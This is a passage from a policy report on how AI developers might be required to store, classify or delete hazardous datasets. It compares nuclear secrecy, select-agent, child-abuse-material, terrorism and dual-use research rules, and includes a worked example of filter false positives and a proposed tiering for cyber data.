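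Complying with the chapter can also create new copies of hazardous material. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. For a test of weapons knowledge, some of those samples may be hazardous. Signatories must also keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years. Any rule that made developers delete hazardous data would need an exception for these records, and the regulator would need its own storage rules.

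### The unpublished federal framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The government must protect the models while it has them, including from insiders. The section on the framework cannot be used to create a licensing requirement, and the order contains nothing about data that developers store.

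The framework might contain rules on datasets, but the government has not published it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of the withheld records, which the government sent to the nonprofit Protect Democracy during a lawsuit over their release. One entry is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. The government withheld it in full under exemptions for classified information, information that another statute protects, and internal deliberations. It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers. Since the document is only seven pages long and deals with access to models,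 it probably contains little about datasets.

Another part of the order does concern stored data. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. Whoever runs the clearinghouse may end up holding information about unfixed flaws from many companies, which would be a more attractive target than Anthropic's list alone. The order sets no rules for storing this information. Protect Democracy requested the terms that companies are given when they join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, apparently the same one, but did not receive them.

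### Company frameworks and government advice

The companies' own frameworks use the same approach as the statutes, since legislators largely copied existing industry practice. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties security to how capable a model is. Its ASL-3 level aimed to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. The measures included requiring two people to authorise access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave the company's network. The speed limit does almost nothing to protect datasets, which are far smaller than weights.

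OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" level of capability. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss stayed below that level, so the requirement did not apply to its release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets security levels according to the harm that could follow if someone stole the weights. In these versions, none of the three frameworks sets a retention period for hazardous datasets or requires an inventory of them. The companies revise the frameworks often, and California now requires a review every year, so a future version could add both.

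The closest thing to official advice on datasets is *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes to detect changes, sorting data by sensitivity, restricting access accordingly, encrypting it and wiping drives securely before reusing them. It also recommends treating a system's output as just as sensitive as its input data, which is a sensible starting point for derivatives.

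But the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for people worried that someone will corrupt their data. Its three main risks are insecure data supply chains, deliberately poisoned data, and drift, where the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data. A developer that followed all of the guidance would have secure storage, but it doesn't address whether the developer should keep a hazardous dataset at all. The guidance is also only advisory, and it covers data used to train and run AI systems, while filtered-out documents are not used for training.

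The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long companies can keep personal data. It covers the flagged conversations of European users but hardly applies to a collection of pathogen papers.

### Proposals on biological data

Officials and researchers have proposed rules for biological data for several years, usually for public databases. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* covers a 2024 report from the US Department of Homeland Security. The department suggested criteria for excluding sensitive data, such as sequences linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease, from public databases that could be used to train AI. It also noted that the United States had no overarching legal framework for AI research and development.

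In August 2026 the research organisation RAND recommended protecting biological tools and datasets as one of nine measures against AI-enabled bioweapons. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that the US could build large "biodata factories" while using tiered access to reserve the most misusable data for legitimate scientists. Guerra worries less about data held by drug and biotechnology companies, because access to it is already restricted. Those restrictions serve commercial interests, so they protect data that competitors would want. A company has less commercial reason to guard text it has decided not to use.

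Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, treat biological data governance separately from general-purpose models, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis. An appendix of about fifteen pages covers legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. They also discuss functional data as a source of resilience and credit a contributor with work on a national data foundry, so, like RAND, they are interested in producing more biological data as well as controlling it. Some earlier bills dealt with a related problem. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, introduced in 2023, concerned screening by companies that make DNA to order and would not have affected the data an AI developer holds.

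### Nuclear secrets

Since 1954 the US Atomic Energy Act has defined Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, or the use of these materials to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. The definition covers unmarked documents and, on the government's reading, a weapon design that a physicist works out at home. In 2001 the Energy Department used the Act to classify parts of a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers.

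Companies that want access to Restricted Data need a permit, and the people who handle it need a security clearance. The companies must store documents in approved containers or vaults and keep records of what happened to each secret document they have held. When they no longer need access, they return the documents or certify that they have destroyed them. Everyone else is mainly prohibited from passing the data on. The maximum penalty is life in prison for someone who intends to harm the United States, and ten years for someone with reason to believe that harm will result.

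A developer's web crawl could already contain Restricted Data, and a capable model could work out more. The developer can't easily check, because the guides that list what is still secret are often classified themselves. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US warheads, worked around this problem. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones. Anthropic then generated a few hundred prompts to test a classifier, which caught about 95% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. The test was small and artificial, but Anthropic got a working filter without holding the secrets, and a biological agency could do the same for some pathogen data.

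Safeguards Information is a better model for AI developers, because it isn't classified and ordinary companies hold it. It mainly describes how nuclear plants and materials are protected, including guard arrangements and the location of alarms. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, anyone who acquires it must protect it. To see it, a person needs a reason, an FBI criminal history check and a finding that they are trustworthy. It must be kept in a locked security container when not in use. Computers that process it can't be on a network open to people without approval, and a company must remove all recoverable traces from a machine before reusing it for anything else. Holders are supposed to destroy documents they no longer need.

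Congress also limited what the commission can restrict. Disclosure must be reasonably likely to cause significant harm by significantly increasing the chance of theft, diversion or sabotage, and the commission may impose only the minimum restrictions needed. This is close to a marginal-risk test. The test is easy to apply to a plant's security plan because the plan exists in few places and the plant wrote it. The same is true of commissioned laboratory protocols, answer keys and lists of unfixed flaws, but not of eight per cent of a web crawl. Processing that much data under the rules for isolated computers would also require building a separate data centre.

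### Material useful to terrorists

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism". In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 years to 15. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person had a terrorist purpose. The House of Lords held in *R v G* (2009) that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, so a street map of London isn't covered even though a bomber might use one.

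A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence. The 2019 amendments give journalism, academic research and not knowing what the document contained as examples. Once a defendant has produced evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The excuse must be objectively reasonable. In *R v G*, the Lords held that a mentally ill prisoner who had collected terrorist material to annoy prison staff did not have a reasonable excuse.

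Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and Anthropic and OpenAI have offices there. If a developer kept filtered-out weapons text on a British server, the text would probably fall within the wording of section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000. The Act doesn't list commercial safety work as a reasonable excuse, but the list is not exhaustive, and building a filter seems to qualify. A prosecution would also need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which makes a case against a safety team very unlikely.

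The defence depends on why someone has the material now. A team that uses flagged documents to test a classifier has a good defence, but it is weaker for a company that still has the documents five years later because nobody deleted them. Section 58 therefore gives developers some reason to delete data they no longer use, but it contains no rules for storing data. It would also be a poor basis for a new rule, because the penalty is prison and a researcher can't be sure in advance that an excuse will succeed.

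### Child abuse images

US law bans possessing child sexual abuse material, and it also requires online providers that find apparent examples on their services to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Police may need the files as evidence, so the provider has to keep something that is otherwise illegal to have. Section 2258A(h) of Title 18 of the US Code sets the terms:

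- The provider preserves the contents of the report for one year. Until 2024 it was 90 days.
- It keeps them in a secure location and limits employees' access to what the preservation duty requires.
- Its storage must be consistent with the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a general set of security practices.
- It may keep the material for longer, but only to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation.

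A neighbouring section requires providers to minimise the number of employees with access to the images and to permanently destroy them when law enforcement asks. The 2024 changes require contractors that store such material for the national center to encrypt it and undergo an independent security audit every year.

AI companies already operate under these rules. OpenAI reported about 75,000 cases to the center in the first half of 2025. The companies therefore have, or should have, a restricted store with a short access list, a purpose for each file and a default end date. Extending that arrangement to the answer key of a bioweapons test would take some work but would not require a new kind of institution.

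The law on child abuse images would be much harder to extend to everything a biology filter removes. Providers find most known abuse images by comparing hashes with a shared list, so two companies will usually agree on whether a known file is covered. No such list exists for hazardous biology, and reasonable experts disagree about individual papers. The law also requires no inspections or inventory, so outsiders can't easily tell how well providers follow it.

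Hash lists also let people search for such material without collecting it. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory used them to look for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to images that developers had used for training. The researchers sent matches to child-protection organisations, which confirmed that more than 1,000 were abuse images. LAION, which publishes the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following year, but it had no control over copies that people had already downloaded.

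### Where the select agent rules stop

The select agent rules cover organisms, toxins and some genetic material, including nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus or that encode a listed toxin in a form that cells or laboratory systems can express. The rules apply only to physical substances, so they do not cover a file containing a listed virus's genome, or papers, protocols and measurements of how mutations change the virus. Registered laboratories must secure the computer systems that control access to their agents and keep inventory records, but this protects the physical stocks. A laboratory that destroyed its stocks and left the programme could legally keep all the files it had made about the virus.

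US export controls cover more information than the select agent rules do. They apply to unpublished technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and toxins, and they treat showing it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Depending on the country, a developer with such data might need a licence before some of its own engineers could open the file. Published information is exempt, as is most research that scientists intend to publish, so the rules don't cover filtered web text. They probably don't cover OpenAI's protocols either, because those describe ordinary laboratory work. Export controls also restrict only who receives the data, not how long a company keeps it.

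### Free speech

A US rule on hazardous datasets would have to comply with the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing, and reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech. A rule that applies to data because of its subject, such as pathogens, would probably face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

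Preventing a pandemic is obviously a compelling interest, but it is harder to show that the rule would help prevent one, which depends on marginal risk. The government could make a reasonable case for restricting possession of unpublished measurements of what makes a virus spread, but a poor one for restricting a company's copy of a web page. This problem doesn't arise with child abuse images, because the Supreme Court has held since 1982 that they have no constitutional protection, and since 1990 that states can punish people for possessing them. No similar exception exists for accurate information about pathogens or software.

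Courts have sometimes accepted limits on dangerous information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and relied on public sources and interviews. Similar material then appeared elsewhere, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful activities. Congress passed a narrower ban in 1999, which covers teaching people to make bombs or weapons of mass destruction only if the teacher intends a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient does. A developer storing data for safety work has no such intent.

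The constitutional risk also depends on what the rule makes a developer do. A ban on publication would be hardest to defend, and an order to destroy lawful documents would probably be nearly as hard. It is unclear whether courts would uphold reporting duties. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, but a list of stored files is more factual than those reports. Security duties carry the least risk, since a developer that encrypts a file and restricts who can open it can still publish whatever it wants. Banks and hospitals have similar duties for customer and patient records.

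A rule that required developers to secure a dataset but let them publish it would have an obvious gap. AI companies rarely want to publish these datasets, because doing so would spoil their tests or help attackers. University scientists do want to publish, so they would be more likely to challenge a rule that also covered them. Political resistance may come sooner than a lawsuit. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House post that rejected government oversight of AI models because of its "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The dual-use research policy largely avoided the constitutional question about restricting publication by attaching its duties to federal research grants, which the largest AI companies don't need.

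## Deciding which datasets are covered

Any rule on storing hazardous data has to define which data it covers. A legislature could list named items, as the United States has done for pathogens. It could describe what the data would enable an AI model to do, as Bloomfield and colleagues do in their Biosecurity Data Levels. Or it could set a threshold for the amount or concentration of hazardous material. Lists have the longest track record.

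### How the select agent list works

Before listing a pathogen or toxin under the 2002 Act, the health secretary must consider its effect on people, how contagious it is and how it spreads, whether treatments and vaccines work, and anything else the secretary thinks appropriate. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the health department's half of the Federal Select Agent Program, breaks these factors down, for example into how long an agent survives in air and how easy it is to produce. The agriculture department lists threats to animals and plants, and some agents are on both lists. The health department alone regulates 36 entries, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations under *HHS select agents and toxins*.

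The secretary must review the list at least every two years. The latest revision took almost five years, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). CDC asked for comments in March 2020, and 325 of the 335 it received supported removing one or more of three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from livestock. A committee of government experts finished reviewing the comments that December. CDC formally proposed the removal in January 2024, and it took effect in January 2025.

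Throughout that time, laboratories had to follow the rules for three species of bacteria that almost nobody thought belonged on the list. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, these were the agents most often registered with CDC in 2024. Commenters complained that the controls had held back vaccines and diagnostic tests and discouraged people from entering the field. The agriculture department's inspection service, APHIS (2024), predicted that lifting the controls would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics".

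The CDC can add agents to its list faster than it can remove them. It listed hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses in November 2021 and published the final rule, with its reasons, in March 2023. A list of datasets that grew quickly and shrank slowly would fill up with datasets that had since become public.

At first, laboratories had much the same duties for every listed agent. In July 2010 President Obama ordered the departments to rank the agents by risk, and the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) introduced the ranking. Tier 1 is for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Laboratories that hold them need stronger security and a health programme for staff. Only nine of the 36 entries on the health department's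 list are in Tier 1, but 119 of the 230 registered entities held a Tier 1 agent in 2024.

CDC considers more than risk when it assigns tiers. In its 2024 revision, it agreed that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin don't meet the Tier 1 standard, because the organism itself doesn't normally cause disease. It kept them in Tier 1 anyway because the toxin was staying there, and laboratories would otherwise have had to apply different rules to the two, sometimes within one experiment. An AI developer would face the same difficulty with hazardous documents and a model fine-tuned on them. Putting both at one level would be simpler, even if one is less dangerous.

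The rules also exclude dead organisms, agents in their natural environment and small amounts of toxin. A laboratory can apply to exclude a weakened strain, but the rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence. Similarly, a rule on data could stop covering a dataset once its holder removed the hazardous passages, and cover it again if someone put them back.

A definition also has to depend on something the holder can check. The CDC proposed listing only the more dangerous of the two types of monkeypox virus, but dropped the idea because the usual tests couldn't tell them apart. A sample of unknown type therefore still counts as a select agent. It would be much harder to test whether data would help a terrorist than to test for a type of virus.

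### When names stop working

A list of pathogens works best when people know which pathogen a sample contains, as when one registered laboratory sends a culture to another. Companies can now make DNA to order, so someone could build a virus from its published sequence without receiving a sample. In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, warned that DNA synthesis was making pathogens easier to obtain, and that natural variation and genetic modification were making it harder to tell which organisms a list of names covers. The board also asked Congress to repeal a law whose definition of smallpox virus included derivatives that share enough of its gene sequence. It argued that similarity alone could not meaningfully define an agent.

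The board's concerns led to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010). The government had asked the report's committee what science would be needed to replace the list with a system that predicted danger from a genome. The committee separated this from the easier task of deciding whether a new sequence belongs to a known group. For that task, a regulator would write a minimal list of parts for each select agent and specify how closely each had to match known examples. A DNA company could then check an order against the definition. The committee called this a "brighter line" around the existing names.

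The National Research Council committee thought predicting a pathogen's danger from its genome was not feasible and might remain so for decades, possibly more than a century. How a pathogen spreads and how sick it makes people also depend on the host and the environment. The decision to list an agent depends on information outside the genome too, such as intelligence reports, public perception and whether a vaccine exists. The committee therefore defended a list based on past experience with pathogens, which it considered the only reliable guide to their danger. It also warned against research meant specifically to improve such predictions, since a tool that recognises dangerous genomes could help someone design one.

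Some of this is now out of date. The committee thought it essentially infeasible to design a new pathogen from scratch, but Bloomfield and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which genome language models designed new viruses that infect bacteria. Predicting how a virus would behave in people, with enough certainty to convict someone, is much harder. The committee's distinction is still useful for datasets, because a developer can check whether a file matches a known item, as companies already do with hashes of child abuse images, but has to predict what a model would learn from the file.

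A list of datasets could cover collections that several companies hold, such as the WMDP biology papers that are available on application. It would miss the protocols, marking schemes and training mixtures that a developer makes for itself, because a regulator can't list datasets it doesn't know about. The committee suggested a partial solution for genetic sequences that were worrying but not on the list. Experts would update a shared database with "yellow flags" as evidence came in. The database could change faster than regulations because it would have no legal force, but the committee did not go as far as recommending that it be built.

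In the 2024 review, one commenter told CDC that a list no longer suited threats such as engineered and unknown organisms, and asked for a tiered, risk-based programme. CDC replied that the law requires it to keep a list, though it might consider more tiers. If Congress wrote a list into a law on datasets, the regulator could not drop it either.

### What the Biosecurity Data Levels cover

The Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues sorts data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from it, with stricter controls at each higher level.

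| Level | What a model could learn | Types of data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | The vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Genome and protein sequences, protein structures |
| BDL-2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Sequences labelled with their effects, measurements of which hosts and tissues a virus can infect, stability and diagnostic data |
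| BDL-3 | What makes viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Sequences labelled with these effects, laboratory tests of them, results from animal experiments |
| BDL-4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Sequences of enhanced variants labelled with their effects, laboratory measurements of the same properties |

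The type of data changes most between BDL-1 and BDL-2, from plain sequences to measurements of what a virus does. From BDL-2 up, the level depends mostly on the virus. The same kind of binding measurement could be BDL-2 for a virus that threatens animals and BDL-3 for one that threatens people.

Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, explained in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, why it would control data rather than models. Academic biologists build on one another's open models, and Pannu thinks security rules for those models would be very hard to introduce. Functional data comes from fewer places because it is expensive to produce and requires a laboratory and expertise. Pannu guessed that 99% of biological data would be BDL-0 and that the top levels would affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer. No figures support the guess, because nobody comprehensively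 tracks such datasets. Pannu added that outsiders can see government-funded work fairly well but private work much less.

The BDL proposal also treats its levels cautiously, as a vocabulary and a set of hypotheses, and calls for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect on a model. Maiwald and colleagues have since run such experiments on viral protein sequences, and their results support putting some controls on BDL-1 data. The results don't show whether functional data deserves a higher level, which would take an experiment comparing what models gain from functional data with what they gain from more sequences.

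The definitions are also still vague. Each level from BDL-1 up covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something, a phrase the paper criticises in US dual-use research policy. The paper calls for a new Pathogen Data Board to replace it with objective rules that specify virus families, data types and quantities.

Most of what large AI companies are known to hold would be BDL-0 under this scheme. All four controlled levels describe viruses, so data on anthrax bacteria would be uncontrolled, although anthrax is a Tier 1 select agent. Pannu concentrates on pandemic viruses because anthrax doesn't spread between people and antibiotics work against it. The scheme's examples are sequences and measurements rather than text, which seems to leave out OpenAI's protocols and marking schemes and nearly everything that Chen and colleagues filtered out. This is deliberate. Pannu told Axios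 that the concern isn't ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. A rule for AI developers could use the same method but would need its own levels for text and tests.

### Data that already exists

The BDL proposal covers only newly created data, so a project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, and a committee would review the decision. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Science*, would have governments regularly reassess the restrictions. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the proposal's controls as focused on new virology data. Neither version of the proposal would require a company to classify a dataset it collected years ago.

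To cover existing holdings, the duty would have to apply to possession instead of creation and set a date by which every holder must have classified its datasets. The select agent rules made a similar change in 2002. They had previously applied mainly to transfers, so a laboratory that kept its cultures and never shipped any had few duties. Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters tried to trace every US laboratory's stocks of the strain involved, but poor records made this difficult and imprecise, according to the National Research Council.

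A rule on existing data would also need an exemption for public material. Without one, BDL-1 would apply to every downloaded copy of a public database of viral sequences, which would burden thousands of biologists without keeping the data from anyone. California's SB 53 has a comparable exemption for information in a model's answers. The exemption should depend on whether the collection itself is public, because public documents that a developer has sorted and scored may not be available in that form anywhere else.

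The levels would also have to cover derivatives of the data, such as trained models. Pannu thinks that anyone who trains a model on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data should share the model only by secure means. The same commentary describes a separate scale by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, that sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with functional data is at the top level. A regulator could use the two scales together and give a fine-tuned model at least the level of its most hazardous training data.

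Somebody would still have to find the data. The podcast's host asked Pannu whether a system could search for hazardous datasets the way wastewater monitoring searches for viruses. Pannu liked the idea but knew of no such system and expected one to take a lot of work to build. Until one exists, regulators would depend on holders to declare what they have.

### Would restrictions have slowed the COVID-19 response?

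*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by the University of Virginia commentator who compared the two scales, praises the BDL proposal and then applies it to research from early 2020. A Chinese researcher made the first genome of the new virus public on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work linked changes in the virus to their effects, so its data would probably be classed as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

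Bloomfield and colleagues want policymakers to lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, and the *Science* version suggests that expert panels could do this. The post's objection is that in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide on an exemption before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and the exemption might have been needed before the panel had even convened.

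In 2024, during a large outbreak of avian influenza, the select agent programme waived some reporting requirements for that virus. But avian influenza was already on its list, and everyone could see the outbreak. For a new virus, it would be safer to reverse the default and keep data on any newly discovered human pathogen open for a fixed period unless a panel decides to restrict it. The drawback is that data published during that period would stay public afterwards.

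An outbreak exemption may also miss older research. Pannu pointed out that the COVID-19 vaccine designers moved so quickly because earlier work on the first SARS virus had shown the importance of the spike protein. If that work had been restricted, an exemption for "the pathogen causing the outbreak" might not have covered it, because it concerned a different virus. Approved researchers would still have had access, so the loss would have come from delays and from excluding scientists who had never applied. An exemption for related viruses would reduce the problem.

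The objection is much weaker against rules on what AI developers keep. Vaccine designers in 2020 relied on data that scientists shared with one another, not on copies inside a technology company. A rule that required OpenAI to lock up its copy of a dataset but did not restrict the original would not slow an outbreak response. The exception would be a company that had paid for measurements nobody else had, and an emergency provision should allow it to share them with public health agencies immediately.

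### A scale for cyber data

The BDL scale measures what a model could learn, which is not the main danger of a list of unfixed software flaws. A scale for cyber data could start with whether a fix exists. The top level would hold flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about, and the next level flaws that they know about but haven't patched. The third level would hold flaws with a patch that many users haven't installed, and the bottom level would hold practice material, such as OpenAI's 264 hacking puzzles, and old flaws in updated software.

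A file with working attack code is more dangerous than a one-line description, and a flaw in software on millions of machines matters more than one in an abandoned project, so these differences could also move an entry up or down. The industry already scores flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Its base score would help with sorting but wouldn't be enough, because it rates the flaw itself and stays the same after a patch.

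This scale would be easier to apply than the BDL, since anyone can check whether a patch exists. Anthropic's ledger already records when the company reported each flaw and how severe it is. The levels would drop as maintainers released fixes, so the strictest controls would apply to a file for weeks or months if the fixes came. Anthropic knows of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it has reported, so most of those entries would still be near the top of the scale.

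Attack code can also teach a model to write more attack code, even after everyone has patched the flaw it exploits. But Moonshot's model weakened only modestly when the company cut such material, so a cyber scale should give more weight to direct use than to training value.

### Amount and concentration

Under the select agent rules, a researcher can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 10,000 milligrams of T-2 toxin without registering. The limit applies to the total one investigator controls at any time, so dividing the toxin among several tubes doesn't avoid registration. In 2024 CDC doubled the limit for one group of toxins to 200 milligrams, after the Department of Homeland Security modelled how much an attacker would need and CDC found that toxins of similar lethality had much higher limits. Researchers below the limits must still record who wants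 a toxin and why before passing it on, and must report suspicious activity.

A size limit could work for training data, because a model usually needs a lot of it. Researchers could fine-tune a filtered model on increasing amounts of a dataset, see where its dangerous skills recover, and set the limit well below that point. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest quantity as one factor in their board's rules. But a size limit wouldn't work for answer keys and lists of flaws, because a single page of these may be hazardous. A limit on total size would also catch huge collections that are almost all harmless, so the share of hazardous documents matters too.

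A calculation with invented numbers shows how low that share can be. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 1 in 10,000 is hazardous. Its filter catches 90% of the hazardous documents (90% recall) and wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand (a 0.1% false-positive rate).

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |
| Filter removes | 90,000 | 999,900 |
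| Filter leaves in the training data | 10,000 | 998,900,100 |

The filtered-out corpus has about 1.09 million documents, and only about 8% of them are hazardous. The filter wrongly flags a small fraction of harmless documents, but the collection has so many of them that they make up most of what the filter removes. The hazardous share depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be about 47% if the false-positive rate were 0.01%, or if the collection had ten times as many hazardous documents.

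Test scores can hide this problem. The same filter would have an F1 score of about 0.95 on a test set in which half the documents were hazardous, but 0.15 on the billion documents. A developer therefore can't work out from a test score alone what share of its filtered-out corpus is hazardous. Chen and colleagues reported a similar test score, 0.94, for Anthropic's filter, but its false-positive rate on real data isn't public, so it may not perform as badly there as the filter in this example.

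A developer also has little reason to fix the false positives. Losing 0.1% of the harmless text barely affects training, and missing a hazardous document seems worse. The false positives only become a problem when a rule applies to everything the filter removed. The company would then have to guard a million ordinary documents as if they were dangerous, and staff who kept finding harmless pages in the secure store would probably stop taking its security rules seriously. Reviewing the documents at one minute each would take one person about nine working years. If the rule were challenged in a US court, the government would have to defend a restriction that mostly applied to harmless text.

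Leaving the whole corpus unregulated would be a mistake too. At 8%, hazardous documents are more than 800 times as common in it as in the original collection, so a thief would have much less sorting to do. The developer could run a second, more careful filter, which would be affordable because it would have to read only about a million documents. If this filter kept 90% of the hazardous documents and 1% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, it would produce a set of about 91,000 documents, 89% of them hazardous. That set would be small enough to store securely and hazardous enough to justify doing so. The remaining million documents would still include 9,000 hazardous ones, just under 1%, so the developer should not treat them as ordinary data.

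A rule that applied only above a certain concentration of hazardous documents would have a loophole, because a company could stay under the limit by mixing in harmless text. If the company also kept the filter's scores, someone could still use them to pick out the hazardous documents. The rule would therefore have to measure the most concentrated set that someone could extract using the labels the company stores with the data. By that measure, a developer that keeps its whole web crawl and a score for every document holds the 91,000-document set, even if it never saved that set as a separate file.

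## What dual-use research policy shows about self-classification

Under US policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), the scientist who wanted to run an experiment first judged whether it met the policy's definition, and then a committee at the scientist's own institution did. AI developers also decide for themselves which of their data is hazardous, but they don't have to consult a committee or satisfy a funder.

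### How a review worked

Under the 2014 policy, the scientist in charge of a project first checked whether it involved any of the 15 listed agents and toxins, which included Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the more dangerous strains of bird flu. If it did, the scientist assessed whether the work might have one of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
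- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct agent

The scientist then sent the project and this assessment to the institution's review committee, which had at least five members. The committee checked the assessment and decided whether the work was DURC. If so, it weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks, for example by tightening security, changing the experiment or limiting what the scientists would publish. The institution had 90 days to send the draft to the funding agency, which had to approve the final plan. The committee then reviewed the plan every year.

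The first step is a matter of fact, because a laboratory knows whether it is working with Ebola. The later steps require predicting an experiment's results and guessing what a stranger might do with them. If the agent wasn't on the list, nobody except the scientist had to consider the question.

### The bird flu papers

The policy came out of a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes between people. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison separately altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity did not consider whether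 the results were too dangerous to publish until both groups had submitted them to journals.

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work, and that the government find a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need. The government never set up such a channel. Flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and required a licence before it could go back to the journal. Both papers were in print by June.

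The US government released its first DURC policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. Patterson (2012), an NIH official, used the H5N1 work as the case study when explaining the policy to university research administrators that June.

By the time outsiders judged the H5N1 results, the data already existed and reviewers and editors had copies, so the only decision left was whether to publish it. A rule on AI developers' existing datasets would start from the same position.

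### From fifteen agents to every pathogen

HHS, the health department, described the 2012 policy for funding agencies as a way to reduce risks and gather information for a later policy. In October 2014, a month after the policy for institutions came out, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially covered about 20 projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them resume.

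HHS ended the pause in December 2017 with a separate framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These were pathogens that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent and that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Agencies had to refer any proposal involving them to a department-level panel before funding it. The rules had by then become hard to follow, and the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reproduced a diagram to compare what each policy covered.

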